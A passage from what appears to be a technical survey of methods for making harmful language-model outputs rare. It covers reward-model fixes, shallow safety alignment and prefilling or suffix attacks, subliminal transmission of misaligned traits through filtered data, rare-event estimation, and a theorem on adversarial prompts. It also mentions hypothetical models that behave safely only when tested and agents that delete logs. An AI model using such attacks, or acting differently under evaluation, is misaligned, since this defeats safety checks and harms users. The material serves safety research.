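One response is to improve the scorer. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small network to an existing reward model. The reward model converts each prompt and response into a vector e and then into a single reward. The added network, f, estimates how plausible each possible reward r is for that vector:

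p(r | e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e)

This energy-based model assigns probabilities to rewards, whereas the other targets in this literature assign them to texts. It is trained on rewards from the original reward model, excluding the roughly 25% of response pairs where those rewards contradict the preference labels. Training adds noise to each reward and teaches the network to distinguish the noisy reward from 768 random alternatives. To score a new response, the method usually starts from the original reward and adjusts it in up to 50 steps towards the most probable value.

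Lochab and Zhang tested how often the reward model ranked the better response first. Except where noted, each test compares two responses, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Original reward model | With the added network |
|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| RMB, harmlessness, best of several responses | 36.8% | 39.4% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| RewardBench, safety | 40.9% | 42.4% |
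| RewardBench, chat | 81.0% | 78.2% |

The method improved most scores, but its safety score on RewardBench was still worse than random guessing. The original reward model had only 44 million parameters, so these results show a very weak scorer becoming slightly better.

They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on the improved rewards and scored it with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. By that measure, the policy reached a higher peak than with the original rewards, and reward hacking began later. But every method they compared eventually led to reward hacking. The added network can correct erratic rewards, but its only input is the original model's vector for a response, so it can't detect a kind of harm that the vector doesn't represent. The labelled preference pairs in f-HAL can supply information that a reward model lacks.

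### Safety in the first few tokens

Even a perfect scorer of complete responses leaves some behaviour unspecified. The KL between two language models is a sum over partial responses, each weighted by how often the first model produces it. If neither the policy nor the target ever starts a response in a certain way, the KL doesn't depend on what the policy would write after such a start.

Suppose a policy matches the filtered model except that it begins a harmful answer once in a million responses and always finishes it. Its forward KL from the target is about 0.000001. But if someone supplies that beginning, the policy completes the harmful answer every time.

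Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar weakness in real models, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests. For each request, they took a harmful answer written by another model and computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token distributions at every position. The KL was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how responses begin.

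Changing how an answer begins is often enough to pass a safety test. The Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time when it answered freely, but only 2.1% to 16.4% of the time, depending on the phrase, when its answers had to begin with a standard refusal phrase. The rate fell because the model had already learned in pretraining that people who start to refuse usually don't go on to help.

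Qi and colleagues explain why training rarely goes deeper than the opening of a response. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

To fix this, they created such examples artificially. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to refuse immediately half of the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. This in effect adds new prompts, each made up of a request and a partial answer, with a refusal as the target response. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests to keep it useful.

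The table shows how often several kinds of attack led Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding optimised text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improved model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

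Shallow alignment is also easy to undo by accident. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original chat model on an ordinary summarisation dataset, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. A modified loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens kept the rate at 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

Later work suggests that models detect more harm than their answers reflect. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response gets longer. The signal is strong at inserted copies of the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, but much weaker at the tokens of the response itself. Training can also affect later parts of a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7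 times as strongly as standard DPO at token positions 20 to 100 across three models. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of an answer.

### When clean data carry a hidden trait

Developers often train one model on another's responses after filtering out anything harmful. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that the trained model can still pick up a trait of the other model, even when the remaining responses have nothing to do with that trait. The full study appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

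Cloud and colleagues started each experiment with two copies of the same model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, through instructions or fine-tuning. The teacher then wrote responses on an unrelated subject, such as continuations of number sequences. The researchers filtered out badly formatted responses and any reference to the trait, then trained the other copy, the student, on the rest.

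Student models trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect. The result also held for other animals, for trees and for teachers that wrote code instead of numbers.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made one teacher broadly misaligned. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its number sequences. The student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. With training data of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, screened for signs of misalignment, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls. Some answers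 recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity.

The researchers inspected many examples by hand and used language models to classify the data, but neither approach reliably revealed the traits. Filtering may have left the traits in the data because a filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of the responses that pass it. If a trait changes how likely the teacher is to produce one acceptable number sequence rather than another, that change remains after filtering. A safe and an unsafe teacher can therefore produce data that look equally clean, just as two different distributions can have the same feature averages.

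The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same starting model or closely matched ones. For example, GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this condition. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix J describe how changes in parameters affect the outputs on the student's training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student reduces the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJ·d. The dot product of this step with d is proportional to

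dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. The argument requires a shared starting point, because otherwise the difference in outputs also reflects the two models' different starting parameters. It covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the transmitted trait will be.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Its rank sets the number of added parameters. They found that, in open models, transmission was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model.

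The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. After training on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Without a system prompt, it did so in at most 13.1%.

This dependence makes accidental transmission less likely but could make it harder to detect. When Nief and colleagues trained the model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in at most 1% under its default prompt. A safety test that used only the default prompt would have missed the trait.

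They could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes the GPT models in which the original effect was strongest, and they studied preferences rather than misalignment. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small image classifier, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation. Nature Asia notes that the use of simple traits, such as favourite animals, is a limitation of the original study, and that further research is needed on how more complex traits might spread.

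### What a score for one response leaves out

Some harms aren't visible in a single response. A summary of someone's daily movements may be useful to that person but dangerous if a stalker gets it, and only earlier messages may reveal who is asking. An AI agent could cause harm by copying a file, giving more people access to it and then deleting the log, even though each action is routine on its own. Welbl and colleagues note that some biases appear only statistically, over many samples.

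A score also can't show why a model behaved well. One model might refuse a dangerous request in every setting, while another refuses only when the prompt looks like a test. If both models assign the same probabilities to responses to the test prompts, every score and divergence computed on those prompts will be the same.

One counter-argument is that y could be a whole conversation, or a record of everything an agent did and observed, because the mathematics doesn't limit it to a single response. A scorer could then judge the complete record, and the developer could filter or tilt the distribution over records as before. The KL penalty would need only the probabilities of the model's own tokens. The probabilities of the user's or environment's responses cancel because they depend on the actions taken, not on which model took them.

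Longer records help with context and sequences of actions, but they also create a new mismatch. Suppose an agent deletes a file half the time, and a backup exists half the time, but the agent doesn't know when. Deleting the file is harmful only if there is no backup. The filtered distribution removes just the harmful quarter of the records, so the agent still deletes the file in a third of those that remain, and a backup always exists when it does. A real agent can't make backups exist, so one that learned to delete the file a third of the time would do harm in one-sixth of cases. To avoid this, the scorer would have to judge the risk the agent took as well as the outcome.

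The experiments on detoxification, reward models and shallow alignment described above scored one response at a time, so they offer little evidence about how well scorers judge whole records of an agent's work. Welbl and colleagues found that their classifier's scores tended to match human ratings more closely on longer continuations. This suggests that more context can help, although their texts were far shorter than a record of an agent's day.

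Even a complete record covers only the situations that arose. The hidden states studied in *Any-Depth Alignment* could provide evidence missing from the text, but they indicate whether a model recognises harm, not whether it will act on that recognition in other situations. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations should also examine where a model and its training data came from. Both kinds of evidence lie outside the response, so a target built only from response scores can't include them.

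## How rare can training make harmful outputs?

Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes and the target is the filtered model, which never gives a harmful response. The trained policy only approximates that target, so it still gives some harmful responses. Their frequency depends on how strongly training discourages them once they are rare.

### A leak that barely changes the loss

Take a policy that follows the filtered model but spends a share ε of its probability on harmful responses. It gives every harmless response 1 − ε times as often as the target does, so

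KL(p*‖π) = −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ε

| Harmful share of responses | Forward KL | Harmful responses in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 1 |

A policy that gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time is only about 0.001 nats from its target (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). By comparison, if the target splits its probability evenly between two harmless answers and a policy splits it 52–48, the forward KL is 0.0008 nats. Correcting this trivial imbalance therefore lowers the KL almost as much as eliminating the harmful responses.

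Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward has the same problem, because eliminating the leak raises the average reward by only 0.001. The reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for a leak of any size, so it can't guide training either.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. If 1% of queries give a model an opportunity to do harm, and it responds harmfully to 0.1% of those, a billion queries produce 10,000 harmful responses. A 99% chance of no harmful response in a billion risky queries requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion.

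### Why reinforcement learning slows down

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning lowers a response's probability directly only when the policy samples it. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, when other responses gain probability or training on similar responses generalises. If one response in a million is harmful, only about one in 2,000 batches of 500 responses contains a harmful one. In the other batches, every response gets the same yes-or-no reward, so subtracting the average reward leaves no training signal.

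The slowdown is severe in a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of harm. If the probability of harm is ε, the pass rate is 1 − ε, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds is −ε(1 − ε). As harm becomes rarer, the gradient shrinks in proportion to ε. As a result, ε falls only as one over the training time, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before.

### Training on the worst responses

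Zhao and colleagues propose RePULSe, which deliberately looks for low-reward responses and makes them less likely. It defines a second target distribution, σ, built from the current policy. One version keeps only responses with rewards below a threshold. The version in their main experiments is

σ(y) = π(y)·exp(−k·r(y)) / Z

where k sets how strongly σ favours low rewards. Because σ contains π(y), it concentrates on bad responses that the policy is still relatively likely to give, and it changes as the policy improves.

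The policy itself is a poor source of samples from σ, since training teaches it to avoid them. RePULSe therefore trains a separate language model, the proposal q, to imitate σ. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from q, and weight each by its score under σ divided by its probability under q.
2. Use the weighted responses to bring q closer to σ.
3. Use the same weighted responses to estimate the direction that makes samples from σ more likely under the policy.
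4. Draw fresh responses from the policy and compute the usual reinforcement-learning update.
5. Combine the two: E_π[(r(y) − b)·∇ln π(y)] − α·E_σ[∇ln π(y)].

Here b is a baseline and α sets the weight of the added term. With α = 0, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The proposal is trained to minimise forward KL, because with reverse KL it could cover only one kind of bad response and miss the policy's other failures. The loss comes from the group's earlier work on twisted sequential Monte Carlo. On average it has the same gradient as DPG, but it works better with small samples. If all the sampled responses to a prompt are identical, the plain DPG update raises that response's probability, which can start a feedback loop. With the chosen loss, the two terms cancel in this case, so those samples produce no update.

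With the threshold version of σ, the added term penalises the logarithm of the harm rate ε, because the average of ∇ln π(y) over the policy's harmful responses equals ∇ln ε. Reducing the harm rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand therefore lowers the penalty by as much as reducing it from one in a million to one in ten million. The table gives the training time in the one-number model, assuming perfect samples from σ and the same learning rate throughout.

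| Reduction in harm | Ordinary policy gradient | With the added term, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 900,000 | 23 |

Samples from real proposals are imperfect, so these numbers show only how the two updates differ in principle. The logarithm also removes the lower limit that a KL penalty sets on the harm rate, because the reward for making harmful responses rarer grows without limit, while removing them all requires only a finite KL divergence.

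Zhao and colleagues first tried a less direct approach, applying an ordinary reinforcement-learning update to the samples from σ. It failed because nearly all the samples were bad. The update favoured the least bad ones, so the policy learned to write mediocre harmful text.

### Results on small models

In one experiment, DistilGPT2, a very small model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the total probability of bad ones could be computed exactly by summing over the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens.

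PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower value, with almost the same average reward.

Without a KL penalty, the RePULSe policy typically just repeated a word, as in "member member" or "contributor contributor". Near the end of training, the proposal's typical output ended in a mild swear word that is not on the list, so the exact calculation did not count it. With a strong KL penalty, the policy wrote phrases such as "good man" and "college professor". RePULSe still reached a lower probability of bad outputs than REINFORCE for a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

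Two larger experiments used a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts, 20,000 in all.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which a response counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Test responses per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the policy as its own proposal. They gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so it made half as many updates to the policy. They computed 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling their results, because a probability near zero doesn't have symmetric errors.

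In both experiments, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs, though on the smaller model this held only where bad outputs were already rare. Some trade-off is unavoidable with a KL penalty, because the tilted distribution has the highest return and still assigns some probability to harmful outputs. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack that appends optimised text to a prompt, but the test used only ten prompts.

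If a run produces no bad response in 10,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so these experiments can't show whether RePULSe gets the rate down to one in a million on realistic text. The same reward model provided the training signal and defined which outputs were bad, so the comparison doesn't measure harms that the reward model misses.

The advantage also depended on training long enough. With weaker KL penalties, policies take longer to converge, and the baselines' extra updates put them far ahead. A policy that starts out very safe could also give the proposal too few bad examples to learn from. The method also creates a model trained to be harmful, which would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked a capable version.

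### Filtered models that no language model can match

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) observe in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can't completely eliminate a response, because every token keeps some probability. This alone barely limits how rare training can make a harmful response, because the remaining probability can be tiny. If a token's score before normalisation is 30 lower than that of the leading token, its probability is below one in ten trillion.

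A developer can also give harmful responses zero probability by removing forbidden tokens at each step and rescaling the rest, but this produces the wrong distribution. In the five-response toy case, responses 1 and 4 both begin with "Sure" and together have 35% of the probability. Blocking response 4 after the model has written "Sure" gives response 1 the full 35%, instead of the 20% it has under the filtered model.

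The correct probabilities depend on whether each possible continuation would pass the test, and for some filters no efficient model can compute them. Kim and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. For example, a base model might write a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which the test then checks. Checking a solution is quick, but deciding whether a puzzle has any solution may be very slow. The filtered model writes only solvable puzzles, each with a correct solution, so while writing the puzzle it must give zero probability to any continuation that would make the puzzle unsolvable.

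Standard language models compute each token in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. If one of them reproduced these probabilities, it could be used to quickly decide whether a puzzle is solvable. For the hardest puzzles of this type, called NP-hard, this would imply P = NP, which almost all computer scientists believe is false. Unless P = NP, standard language models can't match this filtered model, whatever their parameters.

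The theorem shows that such base models and tests exist, but it doesn't show that a harmlessness test is one of them. It also rules out only an exact match. A policy could still produce harmful responses extremely rarely, or never, if it distorted the proportions of harmless responses, in the extreme case by always refusing.

### Rejecting what training leaves

Kim and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires a check at the time of use. Their method, GUARD, trains a policy towards the filtered model and then draws from it until a response passes the test. If π⁺ is the policy conditioned on passing, the output follows π⁺, and

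KL(p*‖π) = KL(p*‖π⁺) − ln(acceptance rate)

The term KL(p*‖π⁺) measures how far the output's proportions are from the target's, and the last term grows as more draws are rejected. Neither term can be negative, so if the forward KL is low, the output must be close to the target and the acceptance rate must be high. With a forward KL of 0.5, for example, at least about 61% of draws are accepted.

| Task | Base model accepts | GUARD accepts | Average draws, before and after |
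|---|---|---|---|
| Include the word "amazing" (Gemma-2B) | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
| Give a sad story a happy ending (GPT-2) | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

For the first task, the comparison of methods allowed 800,000 samples for training. GUARD saves about 433 samples per accepted text, so the savings offset the training samples after roughly 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the compute for parameter updates.

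Instructing the model to use the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the accepted texts were less varied and tended to contain the word near the beginning. The best results came from starting DPG with the instructed model, which produced enough passing texts to learn from, and then using training to correct how often it produced different texts.

These tasks differ from preventing harm, where most responses usually pass. For a policy that is harmful 0.1% of the time, rejection needs only 1.001 draws on average. The main drawbacks would be that the scorer has to run on every response and users have to wait for a complete response before they see any of it. But on a prompt where 99.9% of responses are harmful, getting an accepted response takes 1,000 draws on average, so a developer would need a fixed refusal to fall back on.

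Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only what the scorer detects. If 0.1% of a policy's responses are harmful and the scorer misses 1% of those, about 10,000 responses in a billion are still harmful.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

To claim with 95% confidence that harm is rarer than one in a million, a developer using direct sampling would need about three million responses to each prompt of interest, none of them harmful.

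In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem. They fed random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion samples to select tokens whose chance of being the top choice was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few to see most of these events.

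One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the event and corrects for having chosen them. The other, activation extrapolation, models the network's internal activity. Its most developed version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

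Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an example of the failure. They also suggest training a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause failures and trains on them. RePULSe does something similar, but searches for outputs instead of inputs.

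Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original evaluation had adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion might become nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. This method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be a useful bias for safety.

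### Repeated sampling of safety-trained models

Those experiments used random inputs and fixed the model's choice, whereas Angell and colleagues sampled many responses to each fixed prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer when the model always chose its most probable token, and the share that received at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

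| Model | Most probable tokens | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one response per request would rate four of these models as almost perfectly safe. But the second column is very sensitive to errors by the judge, which is another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. Since Olmo's figure is 17.9%, the judge's error rate was probably well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's responses.

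Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs by altering the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampling from the altered model and reweighting the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They estimated a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. The worst rewording raised it to 19%, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the probability is low for others.

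Later methods can estimate the probabilities of rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's parameters until the event becomes common, while limiting how uneven the importance weights become. The method needs a smooth score that indicates progress towards the event, but no examples of it. The paper tests the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For texts containing particular tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after accounting for training.

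With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability, on average across events. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a precise limit.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without building an altered one. It repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished responses whose internal representations suggest that they will become harmful.

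Any of these searches can miss a kind of harm. The estimate is then usually too low, with no sign of the error, as with the importance weights in DPG.

### Forecasting from a small test

Developers also need to predict how a model will behave on queries they haven't tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts with the most dangerous queries in a test set and the probability that the model shows the behaviour in question on each one. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the highest such probability among many more queries.

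If a share s of queries have a harm probability above some level, the chance that at least one of n queries does is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query, while a test of 100,000 is almost certain to include one. It is hard to estimate s when the test set contains no such query. Extreme value theory estimates it by extending the trend among the worst queries observed.

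Sampling would have taken too much compute for that work, so it used the probability of one fixed harmful text in place of the probability of harm in general. Angell and colleagues instead used their own estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The random split probably put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which would make prediction easier than for new topics. Such forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers have good reason to make theirs different.

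### Can a prompt bring back what remains?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a model keeps any positive probability of a behaviour, there is a prompt that an attacker could use to make that behaviour likely.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, whose weight may be tiny. It assumes that text from the two components stays distinguishable sentence after sentence, and that the ill-behaved component keeps misbehaving when it continues text like its own. Each sentence of a prompt in the ill-behaved style then shifts weight towards that component, as evidence shifts belief in Bayesian statistics.

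Suppose each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one. Seven sentences then make the ill-behaved component the more likely one if its starting weight is one in 1,000, and 21 sentences do so if its starting weight is one in a billion. Making harm a million times rarer on ordinary prompts therefore only triples the number of sentences an attack needs.

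The theorem's assumptions can be challenged. Any model's output can be divided into harmful and harmless responses, but the two parts needn't behave like separate models that a prompt can select between. Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer, which makes harmful text less likely to lead to more of it. A chat model also receives markers showing which text the user wrote, so it can learn not to treat a user's hostile sentences as a sign of how it should continue. And the theorem proves only that a prompt that elicits harmful output exists. That prompt might be hard to find, too long for the model to read or easy for a developer to block.

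The result applies only to the policy itself. If a developer adds a perfect scorer that rejects every harmful response before anyone sees it, the probability of harm is zero for every prompt, so an attacker cannot amplify it. If the scorer is imperfect, the attacker needs a prompt that makes the policy produce the kind of harm the scorer misses. Innocent rewordings had a large effect on Phi-4, which suggests that finding a prompt that shifts the policy may not be the hard part.
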